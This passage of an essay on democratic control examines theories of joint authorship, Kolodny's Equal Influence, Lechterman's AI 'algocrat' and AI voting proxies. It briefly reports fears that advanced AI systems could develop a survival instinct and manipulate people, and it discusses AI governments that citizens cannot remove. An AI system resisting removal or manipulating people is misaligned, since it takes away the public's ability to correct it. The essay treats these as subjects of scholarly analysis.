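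Each of the three adjectives in Pettit's formula, "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious", rules out a different kind of sham control. He explains "unconditioned" with the example of a slave whose kindly master lets him live as he pleases. The slave is still unfree, in Pettit's view, because he does as he pleases only while the master allows it. Citizens whose government follows public opinion out of kindness are in the same position. Their influence must continue even if the government wants to end it, which is why Pettit thinks a people must be ready to resist.

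Influence is "individualized" if every citizen shares in it on equal terms, not just if "the people" have it as a mass. It is "efficacious" if it is strong enough to shape what the state does. By Pettit's rough test, a citizen who loses a vote should be able to regard the result as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile will.

Pettit's demanding condition is that the direction must be one that every citizen willing to live on equal terms with others is actually disposed to accept. Ingham doubts that any such direction exists in a country with both hedge fund managers and assembly-line workers. He argues that Pettit's own model of democracy delivers something weaker. Public debate gradually produces norms that everyone accepts, and the government may not violate them. But a policy can respect every shared norm and still be unacceptable to each citizen, because each has further principles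 that the others reject.

Ingham also shows that such a system can respond to people in the wrong way, dropping a policy because a citizen has come to accept it. In a version of his example adapted to bus fares, a minister can charge 1, 2 or 3 euros and prefers lower fares. Two citizens both accept a norm against running buses at a heavy loss, which rules out 1 euro. The second also thinks passengers should cover the full cost, which only a 3-euro fare would do. The minister is free to choose between 2 and 3 euros and picks 2, which the second citizen finds unacceptable. That citizen then replaces both her norms with one that permits only the existing 2-euro fare. Because the citizens no longer share the norm that ruled out 1 euro, the minister cuts the fare to 1 euro.

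The paper also proves that a government controlled in the way Pettit models must either behave perversely in some such case or let one citizen's norms dictate policy. This is an objection to the model more than to the example of the kindly master, because a citizen can still need protection from depending on her rulers' goodwill even if no policy is acceptable to everyone.

### Many majorities at once

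Ingham's own theory does not require one direction that suits everybody. In *Rule by Multiple Majorities* he argues that many overlapping majorities can have control at the same time. He uses the test he applied to the autocrat and the central banker, in which a group has control if it would get whatever its members came to agree on. Several majorities can pass this test at once, even though they want different things and cannot all get their way.

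Suppose a town has equal numbers of motorists, bus passengers and cyclists, and any two of these groups can vote out the council. If the passengers and cyclists united behind cheap buses, the council would have to provide them. If the passengers and motorists united behind cheap parking, it would have to provide that. Both statements can be true today, even though the groups haven't united behind any policy. Two majorities also can't give the council contradictory orders, because any two majorities in the same electorate share at least one member, and that person can't put two incompatible policies first.

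In an electorate of 1,000,001, 2^1,000,000 different groups of voters could form a majority, and each voter belongs to slightly more than half of those groups. This gives each voter a share in controlling politics, whether or not she agrees with the winning majority.

The theory also avoids the political scientist William Riker's famous objection that "the will of the majority" often refers to nothing. In *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, Ingham (2013) gives the example of a war in which a majority opposes each of the three options (escalating, stopping and carrying on). In *Social Choice and Popular Control*, he argues that majorities can have control even then, because popular control doesn't require a single popular will, and he offers a model in which majorities control politicians whose only task is to redistribute money.

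### Power with others, and joint authorship

Abizadeh responds to the claim that individual voters are powerless by arguing that much of our power is power we have with other people. He distinguishes this from the power to get one's way despite others' resistance, which a voter in a large country has almost none of. But if she and many others tend to vote alike, each of them regularly contributes to the results they want. Her power therefore depends on how other people are likely to vote as well as on the weight of her ballot.

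The theory has the awkward consequence that if half the country comes to support cheap buses overnight, the passenger becomes more powerful even though she hasn't changed. Dowding would call that good luck. Abizadeh has a partial answer, since someone who is merely lucky gets what she wants without doing anything, whereas the passenger's vote is one of the causes of the cheaper fare. But she gained the extra power because other people came to agree with her, and she could lose it if they changed their minds.

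Lovett and Zuehl argue that citizens jointly author a law if it expresses their joint intention. A joint intention requires more than similar votes, and they set three conditions for having one. Each person must aim for the group to do something together. Each must have a plan for contributing, and the plans must fit together. Most must also be disposed to carry out their plans if, and only if, they think enough others will do the same.

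Their example is Social Security, the American pension system. They imagine that by 1932 many Democratic voters wanted to create it together and planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt if enough others might do the same. Roosevelt won, his party gained large majorities in Congress in 1934, and the law passed the following year. If the voters' intention led to the law in this way, they were its joint authors, though none of them could have created or stopped it alone.

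These conditions exclude people born on a Tuesday, because they have no shared aim. They also exclude many real voters, since someone who votes out of habit, without thinking about what others will do, may share no joint intention with anyone. Lovett and Zuehl accept that apathetic and badly informed citizens miss some of the value of self-government. Most theories of joint intention require the members of a group to know about one another's attitudes. Lovett and Zuehl think this is too much to ask of millions of strangers, but they don't work out what should replace this requirement.

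### A majority that cannot coordinate

If 600,000 of the million voters prefer a new party to either of the old ones, they have enough votes to put it in power. But each of them may vote for an old party because they expect the others to do so. In that case their numbers give them no real power, just as the conscripts who built the pyramids had to obey their overseers despite outnumbering them.

Lovett and Zuehl reply that the important question is why a group fails to coordinate. They compare voters with soldiers in the American army that helped liberate France. The privates presumably shared the generals' goal, so they got the result they wanted. But if they had preferred to liberate Belgium first, anyone who tried to organise them to do so would have faced a court martial. Citizens of a democracy can organise for a different policy without being punished.

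Elections make this even easier. The 10,000 deserters in the example never have to meet or trust one another. The election gives them a date, a short list of candidates and an official count, and they can learn from opinion polls roughly what everyone else will do.

This answers the objection for the choice between A and B. It is much less convincing for the new party, because that party's supporters need to change what they expect one another to do, and a law against punishing organisers will not change those expectations. A majority's control seems strongest over the options already on the ballot and weaker the further its wishes are from those options. Yudkowsky's voters, who could replace both parties but never do, may be an example.

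### The outvoted

If A wins by 510,000 votes to 490,000, it is hard to see what the 490,000 have controlled. The theories give different answers.

Goldman treats votes as opposing forces. *Why Citizens Should Vote* compares them loosely to vectors, and *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), a blog post about the paper, describes votes against the winner as counteracting the votes for her. The comparison is partly right, because each vote for the loser raised by one the number of votes the winner needed. But votes for the loser did not change who won, so they are a poor example of control.

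Ingham has a better reply, which is that voters who lose today belong to many other majorities that could win, and a government that knows this has some reason not to ignore them. In the town of motorists, passengers and cyclists, the council has reason to consider the cyclists even if they lose a vote on parking, because the cyclists and passengers could together vote it out.

Lovett and Zuehl concede that people who lose on an issue do not author the decision, and so have less self-government than the winners. They add that most losers have won before, and that a new government mostly makes small changes to the body of law that earlier majorities created. People who disagree on the details of a policy can also jointly author its outline. British citizens may disagree on whether the National Health Service should get £190 billion or £200 billion, but nearly all of them intend that it should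 exist.

These arguments offer little to a group that loses every vote. If the motorists are 70 percent of the town and never need anyone else's votes, the passengers belong to many possible majorities that will never form. Abizadeh's point about permanent minorities applies to them, and Lovett and Zuehl agree that such groups share relatively little in self-government. They take this as a reason to make decisions in smaller communities, where fewer people disagree. Pettit's tough-luck test gives a similar result, because someone who has lost every vote for thirty years has good reason to think it isn't luck. The defenders of joint control therefore have an answer for people who sometimes lose, but for permanent minorities they have mostly explained the problem rather than solved it.

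### From "we" to "I"

The remaining objection is that all of this is true of groups but not of their individual members. An orchestra can fill a concert hall with sound, but it doesn't follow that the second oboe can. *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?* notes that citizens might be responsible for a result either collectively or individually, and that recent writers have mostly chosen the collective account because the individual one faces a major obstacle. Kolodny has pressed a version of the objection against theories of self-government, and Pettit answered him in a 2026 paper.

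Lovett and Zuehl think this objection mistakenly assumes that a person is the author of a policy only in proportion to her own influence on it. In a country of 300 million, that would give everyone almost no authorship. They argue that her authorship depends instead on the influence of the intention she shares with other citizens, which is large because so many people share it. Her own influence only has to be more than zero. Similarly, when a brick breaks a window, each of its atoms contributes, and the brick's contribution is no smaller because it has so many atoms.

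They test this with a case in which you and all your fellow citizens vote on whom you should marry. If joint authorship is as good as individual authorship, you seem to have lost nothing. They reply that you would often be outvoted, and that even if you won, you could easily have lost. A person who chooses her own spouse would have got her way in a wide range of circumstances, whereas a voter on the winning side gets her way only when enough others agree.

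The reply works as a defence of joint authorship, but it concedes that the individual voter lacks control. Control is very nearly the same as getting one's way in a wide range of circumstances, and the voter on the winning side doesn't have that. Ingham's majorities don't give the individual control either, because each majority would get what it wanted, but the passenger would get what she wanted only if a majority came to want it too.

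So "we control the government" does not imply "I control the government", and the best defenders of the joint view don't claim that it does. They can claim that the passenger belongs to groups that have control, that her vote is a real part of how those groups exercise it, and that she holds this position without anyone's permission. Whether to call this a share of control or only a share in it is partly a matter of words. But it is more than a subject has under even a generous dictator, and counting tied elections does not measure that difference.

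### What ending elections would take away

According to the argument for indifference to AI government, the losses to individuals add up to very little. On the joint view, the losses to groups count as well. Under an AI government that could not be removed, the 10,000 deserters' chance of changing who governs would fall from 19 percent to zero. A bloc of 500,001, which can now choose the government with certainty, would lose that power, as would every other possible majority in the country, including those that have not yet formed.

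Lovett and Zuehl think good laws wouldn't make up for this. They admit that a society as unjust as ours would have weighty reasons to adopt their perfectly just legislative algorithm, but think it would still lose something. Their objection is a high-tech form of the old complaint that a constitution nobody can amend puts the living under the rule of the dead. Kapelner (2021), in *Ruling together*, mentions rule by algorithms among the alternatives that defenders of democracy may have to answer. He argues that democracy is valuable because citizens establish justice for one another as co-authors of their basic rules, which they could not do if the rules were simply handed to them.

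Ingham's and Pettit's theories have different implications for an AI system that nobody can remove but that faithfully does whatever most people want. By Ingham's test alone, majorities would still have control, because they would get any policy they came to agree on. Pettit's theory implies that the system would be a kindly master if it followed the public only because of how it was built and the public could do nothing if it stopped, because the public's influence would then not be unconditioned, as he requires. Lovett and Zuehl, however, think a mere algorithm cannot coerce anyone because it is not an agent. If they are right, someone who objects only to coercion or mastery would have no objection to the algorithm, and the loss would have to lie in what citizens no longer do together.

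If an AI government were removable, majorities would keep their power to dismiss it. Lovett and Zuehl discuss a similar human case, a community whose elders decide everything but would lose their position at once if people turned against them. Lovett and Zuehl conclude that the people have authorship of being ruled by the elders, but not of what the elders decide, unless the people's wishes also determine the policies.

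## The view that democracy rests on equality or good results, not on control

Some philosophers defend democracy without claiming that it gives citizens much control. Niko Kolodny thinks democracy matters because it stops some people from standing above others. Instrumentalists think it matters because it tends to produce better government than the alternatives. The passenger's 1 in 57,000 chance of deciding an election does not undermine either view, because neither bases democracy's value on that chance. Kolodny and the instrumentalists would find it harder to explain what would be wrong with a just and competent AI government that nobody could dismiss.

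### What Kolodny thinks democracy is not for

In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) rejects the familiar views that the point of democracy is to give people what they want, make them self-governing, or offer them worthwhile civic activities.

A dictator who happens to favor low bus fares could also give a bus passenger what she wants. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) replies to critics by separating whether a decision is good from whether it is democratic. A representative who defies the voters may be right, and may even be doing what she ought to do on balance, but she isn't acting democratically.

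The appeal to self-government faces a different problem, which is that the law remains an outside power over the passenger unless she somehow gives its orders herself. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, quotes Kolodny, who calls this "commands that you give yourself" and thinks no state can achieve it. A passenger who voted for a 2-euro fare and has to pay 3 euros didn't give herself that command. Theories of joint authorship try to avoid the problem by saying that citizens make the law together, but Kolodny doubts that belonging to a self-governing polity is valuable.

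He doesn't think public debate is enough on its own either. He imagines a "highly deliberative autocracy" where people have a lively debate about the reasons for and against each decision, and the autocrat then does whatever he thinks best. Such a country wouldn't be a democracy, even if everyone in it understood the arguments about bus fares very well.

### Standing above and below

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that much of our political thinking comes from a concern not to be anyone's inferior. His extreme cases of inferiority are slavery and caste. A slave is under the power of a particular master, while members of a low caste may have no such master but still have less power or receive less regard than others.

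An example from Kolodny's 2025 replies shows the difference. In a society without cabs, private drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but never to black ones. No driver interferes with anybody by driving past, yet white people can get things from others that black people can't. People can also be regarded unequally when their power is equal. If the law announced harsher punishments for assaults on white people, but both groups were equally safe in practice, he would still object to the difference in status.

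Kolodny doesn't object to all unequal power. A flight attendant can order passengers to sit down, but only on the plane and only about a few things, and anyone who dislikes it can avoid flying. The state's power lasts, covers most of life and is very hard to escape. He also insists that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people," so the worry about the transport minister is that one human being decides what others must pay.

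His remedy, which he calls Equal Influence, is that anyone subject to such power should have as much opportunity as any other individual for informed and autonomous influence over how it is used. If this holds, the passenger can't point to anyone and say she is under them. The amount of influence doesn't matter, as long as nobody has more than anyone else.

For formal voting rules, Kolodny measures influence as the Penrose-Banzhaf index does, by treating every pattern of other votes as equally likely. Suppose two constituencies each elect one member. A voter in the first has 10,000 fellow voters, and a voter in the second has 40,000. The coin formula gives the first voter about a 1 in 125 chance of breaking a tie and the second about 1 in 250, so their influence is unequal. If both had 40,000 fellow voters, their influence would be equal, but the first voter would have less than before.

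The measure ignores how people actually vote. Pettit points out that a country with a permanent minority or gerrymandered constituencies could pass the test. The bus passengers in a town of motorists could lose every vote for thirty years and still count as having equal influence. Kolodny acknowledges this, and calls the assumption behind the measure "utterly artificial and unrealistic." He also discusses equality of informal influence, such as the power that comes with money. This would demand much more, but he thinks achieving it may be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it could restrict free expression.

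### Equal shares of nothing

If only equality matters, it is unclear why anyone needs any influence at all. Suppose a city of a million citizens set its bus fare by drawing one citizen's ballot from a hat. Each citizen would have a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the fare. If the city tossed a coin instead, no citizen would have any influence, but they would all still be equal.

Kolodny has a good answer when the rulers are human. A dictator's subjects may all have zero influence, but Equal Influence also compares each of them with the dictator, who does have influence, so equality among the subjects is not enough. Equal powerlessness would not excuse unequal laws either. In response to Alexandratos, who thinks Kolodny's picture of human beings is too individualistic, Kolodny says that people who are all equally unable to change their society's norms would still have a complaint if those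 norms gave some of them more power or regard than others.

But elected governments also seem to fail the test, because a minister who sets fares has far more influence over them than a passenger does. The 2018 paper *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* argues that representative democracy is inherently problematic on grounds of equality because officials have wide discretion between elections.

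Kolodny's solution combines two principles, which *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence* (Bistagnino, 2025) summarises. The first, Supersession, is that if one body controls the officials who have power over you, you are under that body and not under the officials. The second, Downward Equalization, is that equality at a higher level of decision-making makes up for inequality at a lower one. So if the people as a whole control the minister, and each citizen has an equal share in the people's decisions, the passenger isn't below the minister.

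This works only if the people control the minister. Kolodny thinks that this requires citizens not only to choose and remove officials but also to influence what they do in office, and that the law must keep officials within limits. So although his theory places little weight on how much influence one citizen has, it requires citizens to have a good deal of control together, at least while other human beings hold office.

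If a coin toss sets the fare instead, nobody decides it, so the passenger isn't below anyone. Someone could still object that coin tosses produce bad fares, but that objection is about results. An AI government might treat people as equally as a coin toss does and make much better decisions.

### What the critics made him clarify

Bistagnino thinks Kolodny's picture of control is too one-directional. She sees representation as a conversation in which citizens and politicians change each other's minds, and fears that he reduces politicians to people who carry out orders. She draws on the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who writes that some representatives act on how they expect voters to judge them at the next election, some follow their own values, and some speak for groups that never elected them.

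Bistagnino argues that if Kolodny rejects these as undemocratic, his theory is too narrow. If he accepts them because such politicians serve the public interest, he may have to accept a benevolent government of experts for the same reason.

Kolodny replies that he can accept some of them. A politician who tries to do what voters will want at the next election is still trying to do the people's will. Even one who follows her own judgement might be doing so, if voters elected her to do whatever she thought right. He considers this last case highly unrealistic, since voters normally have some idea of what a candidate favours. But it suggests that an AI system that followed its own judgement could count as democratic if citizens chose it for that reason and kept the power to choose again.

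He admits that his book was unclear about rule by experts, and he distinguishes two levels of power. Moderate power, such as that of flight attendants and professors, is acceptable if it serves reasons that aren't personal to the holder, such as the public interest, and carries no more discretion than those reasons require. Power at the highest levels of the state must also satisfy Equal Influence. Benevolent experts would therefore have no right to run the country on their own, even if they ran it well.

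His explanation makes an AI government harder to rule out, though he doesn't discuss one. He says that when people in power serve impersonal reasons and have little discretion, being under their power is more like not being under a natural person at all. Under a government with no human rulers, people would actually be in that condition, which a human minister can only approach.

### How domination differs from subordination

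In a draft paper for a New York University seminar in September 2026, Pettit compares Kolodny's concern about inferiority, which he calls subordination, with his own concern about domination. In Pettit's sense, a person is dominated if some agent can interfere more or less at will with her basic choices. The agent can be a company or a state as well as a human being. Kolodny allows that a state can have a will, but thinks people can be inferior only to other people, not to a collective body. On his view, ranking a citizen below a state would be "a kind of category mistake."

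Attitudes also affect subordination and domination differently. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. Kolodny counts power as subordinating only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker one submits to it. Pettit argues that Torvald's goodwill could therefore end Nora's subordination, especially if he regretted having the power. But she would still be dominated, like the slave with the kindly master, until the law took that power away.

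Pettit suspects that Kolodny's theory makes democracy less important than most political philosophers do. He quotes a passage from Kolodny's 2023 book that leaves open whether Equal Influence is required at all. This is a fair reading of the book, but Kolodny says in his 2025 replies that Equal Influence is required for at least the higher levels of the state.

Kolodny objects that if the people are strong enough to check the state, they may also be strong enough to dominate each citizen, and then nobody can escape domination. Pettit answers by distinguishing groups that can form new plans from groups that can only carry out ready-made ones. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them a joint plan for attacking cyclists. Likewise, voters have a plan for replacing a government but none for dominating an individual citizen. This answer is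 less convincing in a country where a referendum can remove a minority's rights, because the majority there has a ready-made plan for harming the minority.

Although Pettit doesn't discuss AI, his definition of an agent seems to cover it. He counts a system as an agent if it reliably achieves its goals in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. An AI government that used traffic data to set fares, and changed them as traffic changed, would probably qualify. Lovett and Zuehl, who think a mere algorithm isn't an agent, would have to reject Pettit's definition or deny that such a government meets it. If the definition is right, an AI government that citizens couldn't remove could dominate all of them without subordinating any of them.

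### Democracy as a means to good government

Instrumentalists judge a political system by its results. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman lists the results they usually credit to democracies: respect for human rights, peaceful settlement of conflicts, prosperity, less inequality, and policies that people want. On this view, elections have no value apart from what they achieve, so anyone who could govern better without them would have a better claim to rule.

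Critics of democracy made this argument for wise human rulers long before anyone made it for AI. The philosopher David Estlund calls rule by the wise "epistocracy" and thinks democrats should take seriously the possibility that they have no answer to the argument for it. An instrumentalist can usually reply that people disagree about who is wise, and that wise people with unchecked power may use it to benefit themselves.

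Lechterman designs his thought experiment to make such replies harder. He imagines an "algocrat", an AI system that rules by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It has read everything in digital form. These records favour some groups over others and are overwhelmingly recent, but the algocrat has also read the critics who explain these biases, and it corrects for them.

It knows what citizens want but doesn't have to do it. It judges which preferences are relevant to a decision and how to settle conflicts between them fairly. If 70 percent of citizens wanted to end every rural bus service to pay for cheap city buses, it might refuse because villagers would then have no way to reach a hospital.

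An instrumentalist may object that current AI systems are biased and that hackers or owners could manipulate them. Some people also fear that advanced systems would develop a survival instinct and manipulate human beings. Lechterman accepts these as reasons not to hand over power now. But he argues that if engineers solved these problems, a consistent instrumentalist would have to see handing power to the algocrat as a moral obligation.

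This seems logically right, but much depends on the "if". Suppose an AI government makes each citizen $500 a year better off than elected politicians would, but each year has a 2 percent chance of going permanently wrong, after which it makes each citizen $2,000 a year worse off. Over fifty years, citizens who can't remove it can expect about 31 good years and 19 bad ones, which leaves each of them about $22,000 worse off on average. If they can dismiss it after one bad year and return to elected politicians, each ends up about $14,000 better off on average.

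An instrumentalist therefore has a reason, unrelated to the value of voting, to want an AI government that can be removed. That reason disappears if the chance of failure is zero, as Lechterman's hypothesis comes close to assuming, and it weakens if voters are likely to dismiss a good system by mistake. But nobody could be sure beforehand that a system would stay reliable for fifty years, and an instrumentalist has to choose on the evidence available at the time.

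### An AI ruler and the people behind it

Lechterman also cautiously concludes that even the argument from social equality may not rule out the algocrat. Democrats who value equality object to giving some people more power because it suggests that they are wiser or worthier than others. He replies that the algocrat's intellectual superiority wouldn't be in doubt, and that it isn't a human being with whom citizens have social relations. It wouldn't live among them and demand privileges, as a dictator does.

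Kolodny's theory supports a stronger conclusion. If only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another, then nobody can be inferior to the algocrat, however much power it has.

But any real AI system depends on those who choose how to train it, those who own its computers and those who repair them. With an AI government, as with a human one, we should ask who would still have power without an official title.

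The people who repair the system are the easiest case. A technician who replaces a broken part has some power over everyone who depends on the system, but if she can't change any decisions, she is more like the flight attendant than the minister. By Kolodny's 2025 standard, it may be enough that she serves the public and has almost no discretion.

The case is very different if the system has an owner who can retrain it. If the system would raise bus fares whenever she wanted, she controls fares as Ingham's autocrat controls monetary policy. She then has more influence than the passenger, which violates Equal Influence at the highest level of government.

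The owner might, like Torvald at his best, wish she didn't have this power. On Pettit's reading, Kolodny would then have less to complain about than Pettit would. But Kolodny might still have a complaint, because he also counts it as submission if the weaker party feels grateful to the stronger for not using her power. Citizens who knew that one person could rewrite their laws might well feel grateful that she didn't.

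The builders are the hardest case if they lose all access once the system starts. Their choices might influence fares for decades, but they would pay the same fare as the passenger and have no more say over next year's. Their greater influence would be entirely in the past, like that of people who wrote a constitution and then died. The passenger could perhaps complain that she had no part in the original choice, but citizens could avoid that complaint by voting on the system's design before it starts.

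Equal Influence would thus rule out an AI government that its owners control. It would allow one that all citizens control equally, and it doesn't clearly rule out one that nobody controls, although these two differ greatly in how much control citizens have. The algocrat avoids the objection about owners most fully if no human can alter it, but that is also when an instrumentalist should worry most about a mistake.

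### Living in a world that others made

Some philosophers defend democracy by appealing to people's agency. As Lechterman presents their argument, a system could reliably serve our interests and make no one inferior, yet its policies wouldn't come from us. Having a voice in politics lets people see their society as partly their own work. Under the algocrat, they might feel alienated from a world that was good for them but that they hadn't helped make.

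This argument applies even to an AI system with no owners and no faults. But Kolodny can't easily use it, since he rejects autonomy and self-government as justifications for democracy. Its defenders also have to explain how much people see their own agency in politics now. The bus passenger in the town of motorists has a vote, but it has never changed a policy. She might feel just as alienated by thirty years of defeats as by an algocrat that finally gave her a bus service. She could answer that under elections she can still argue and try to win next time.

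Lechterman grants that non-alienation matters but says its weight is unclear, since many people might give it up for a dramatic reduction in injustice. He cites a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75 percent in China, 40 percent in the United States and 31 percent in Britain. The survey suggests that many people don't regard human politicians as essential to feeling at home in their society. It doesn't show that they would accept an algocrat, because replacing some politicians is much less drastic than giving up elections for good.

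It is also unclear how much justice would make up for the loss. A citizen might accept the algocrat if it would end child poverty, but refuse if it would only take 20 cents off the bus fare. The argument from alienation explains why she would be giving something up in both cases, but not how large the gain in justice should be before she accepts.

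## The view that AI could give citizens more control

Lechterman's algocrat would govern in place of citizens. Other writers propose instead to give each citizen an AI system that votes on laws as she would. The physicist César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, came up with this idea in January 2018 and presented it in a TED talk. He opened the talk by noting that, over the previous thirty years, median turnout was 67 percent in presidential elections around the world and 42 percent in elections to the European Parliament.

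Offering people more chances to vote has not solved the problem. In *Augmented Democracy*, an FAQ about the talk, Hidalgo describes a project that let Madrid residents decide how to spend 30 million euros of public money. Few proposals got more than a few dozen votes. He concludes that people lack the time and attention to take part, not ways to communicate. He proposes the AI proxy, which he calls a "digital twin", as a remedy.

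Supporters of proxies disagree about how much power to give them. Hidalgo wants unofficial, non-binding experiments. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, wants every citizen's bot to vote on every legislative proposal, which she sees as a return to direct democracy. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes several possible roles. A proxy might only advise a citizen on ballot measures, she might authorise it to vote for her, or millions of proxies might debate and pass laws in a single legislature.

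### How little a ballot conveys

In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), Schneier compares a ballot to a restaurant menu. Diners could tell the chef a lot about what they like, but the chef can't talk to everyone, so they each pick a dish from a list. Voters likewise have detailed views on many subjects, but must pick one of two candidates, or at best one of four or five.

Information theory gives this loss a number. If an observer thinks a voter will choose candidate A with probability p, her choice conveys on average

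H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1, so a choice between two candidates conveys at most one bit. If everyone is already 90 percent sure that she will vote for A, her ballot conveys only 0.47 bits. By contrast, 200 yes-or-no votes on separate bills could convey up to 200 bits. There are two ways to fill in the first ballot and about 1.6 × 10^60 ways to fill in the second.

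The real gain would be smaller, because people's views on different issues tend to be correlated. If someone who knew which party the bus passenger supports could guess each of her 200 votes with 90 percent confidence, the votes would add at most 94 bits to what he already knew, which is still far more than one bit.

But proxies would give citizens more control only if the proxies' votes counted, and in Hidalgo's experiments they would not. Otherwise, proxies would only tell politicians what citizens want. A polling company could do that today by asking the passenger the same 200 questions, and a minister could read her answers and ignore them.

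### How a proxy would vote on a bus fare

Suppose parliament is considering 200 bills this year, and one of them would cut the bus fare from 3 euros to 2 and pay for it by charging more for parking.

The passenger's proxy first has to learn what she thinks. Hidalgo distinguishes active data, such as her answers to a questionnaire, from passive data, such as what she reads and buys. She might tell the proxy that she wants lower taxes and give it access to records of the bus pass she buys every month. In his design, she keeps this data in her own data store and can withdraw it at any time.

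The proxy then uses the data and the text of the bill to predict how she would vote. It might estimate an 80 percent chance that she would support the bill. Schneier and Sanders suggest that a proxy should ask the citizen when it isn't confident, and that each citizen should set how often her proxy consults her. This proxy might ask whether she would still want the cheaper fare if visitors had to pay more to park at the hospital.

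When she sets that level, she has to choose between answering more questions and accepting more wrong votes. Suppose the proxy is 95 percent sure about 150 of the bills, and that it is right 95 percent of the time when it is that sure. If it votes on those 150 and asks her about the other 50, it will get seven or eight votes wrong.

A proxy could also bargain. Take the town with equal numbers of passengers, motorists and cyclists, and suppose they value two proposals like this:

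| | Cheap buses | New road | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | +8 | −2 | +6 |
| Motorists | −2 | +8 | +6 |
| Cyclists | −1 | −1 | −2 |

In separate votes, each proposal loses two groups to one. If the passengers' and motorists' proxies agree to support both, the package wins two to one. Members of parliament already make such deals, but voters in a referendum can't. Schneier and Sanders think proxies could make direct democracy more flexible, because citizens could vote on many versions of a proposal instead of waiting years to try again after a badly worded one fails.

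Afterwards, the passenger can look at what her proxy did. Hidalgo wants the proxy to show which data led to its suggestion, and wants her to be able to correct it or switch to a different algorithm. Lavi compares the proxy to a lawyer, who has expertise but works for the client. In Lavi's model, the owner decides how much freedom to give the proxy and when to step in.

### More votes, but not more decisive ones

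The passenger now has a say in 200 decisions instead of one, but she is no more likely to settle any particular one. If each vote were as close as the election between A and B, with a million other voters, she would have a 1 in 57,000 chance of breaking a tie each time, and about a 1 in 285 chance of doing so at least once in the year. Most of the votes would probably not be that close. If 60 percent of voters were expected to support a bill, with the same 2-point standard deviation, her chance would be about 1 in 13 billion.

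If AI proxies voted for everyone, the result would represent the public better, but each vote could be less likely to decide it. When 420,000 of a million citizens vote, which matches the median turnout in European Parliament elections, a voter's chance of breaking a tie in the race between A and B is about 1 in 24,000. If all million votes were cast, the chance would fall to 1 in 57,000.

Groups have more to gain. The 10,000 voters angry about bus fares had to abandon candidate A, even if they liked her other policies, to have a chance of changing anything. If they could vote on the fare itself, they could oppose it and still support her. Proxies might also help the 600,000 people who prefer a new party but keep voting for the old ones because they expect everyone else to. Each could tell her proxy to support the new party only if at least 500,001 others had given the same instruction.

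So the case for proxies is mainly about what citizens control together. The passenger would control her proxy if she could correct or dismiss it without relying on the goodwill of the company that runs it, but that would only give her control over her own vote, which she already has.

### What experiments have found

This assumes that a proxy can accurately infer a citizen's views. The most detailed test is in Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). Its first chapter draws on a 2024 paper he wrote with Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo.

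During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers on a website compared pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and chose the one they preferred in each pair. One choice was between acting against tax evasion and selling more state-owned companies. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the participants, along with details such as their age, sex, education, location and political orientation. They then tested how well the models could predict the other half's choices from those details alone.

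The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 77 percent of the choices correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon got 69 or 70 percent. BERT, an older and simpler model included for comparison, got 51 percent, about the same as tossing a coin.

They also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models were more accurate in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both proposals came from the same candidate's programme, the bundle rule couldn't make a prediction, but the models were right between 65 and 77 percent of the time. This supports the claim that elections lose information, because people's choices followed patterns that can't be predicted from their political camp.

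But an accuracy of 70 percent is poor for a proxy. It would cast 60 of the passenger's 200 votes against her wishes. If yes and no were equally likely and the errors were random, the 200 votes would convey only

200 × [1 − H(0.7)] ≈ 24

bits about what she wanted. At 77 percent accuracy the figure would be 44 bits, and at 95 percent it would be 143.

All six models also predicted choices more accurately for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurately for people with a college degree than for those without one. The models sometimes changed their answer when the researchers reversed the order of the two proposals. In some cases they gave the same answer in both orders less than 70 percent of the time.

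The experiment may underestimate what a personal proxy could do. Its models date from 2023 and 2024, and they weren't given any earlier choices by the person whose votes they were predicting. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes proxies for shareholders, cites a 2023 study by Small and colleagues that did supply people's earlier votes. The language models in that study predicted votes on new statements accurately, and their confidence matched how often they were right. The passenger would need that match to decide when her proxy should ask her. Gudiño-Rosero still concludes that language models aren't ready for full use as proxies.

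Even if few citizens should trust an AI model with their votes, models may be ready sooner to estimate what a whole group wants, as an opinion poll does. The results from a random 5 percent of the Brazilian participants, or about 13 people, accounted for only about 30 percent of the variation in the proposals' popularity among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised the figure to about 75 percent.

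Citizens can also ask an ordinary chatbot how to vote. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash data on 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. The data covered their views on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate change, and how much they cared about each issue. Gemini recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for in a slim majority of cases, but its advice risked making the match worse for just over 10 percent. People with little education or interest in politics, who use existing voting-advice websites least, stood to gain most.

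The results suggest that a chatbot could make it much easier to find a suitable party. Downs thought the effort this takes would keep voters ignorant. The results don't show that most Germans voted wrongly, because people also choose parties for reasons other than these three issues.

### When many proxies make the same mistake

Random mistakes matter surprisingly little in a large vote. Suppose 51 percent of a million citizens want the cheaper fare, and each proxy has an independent 30 percent chance of voting the wrong way. The expected share of votes for the cheaper fare is

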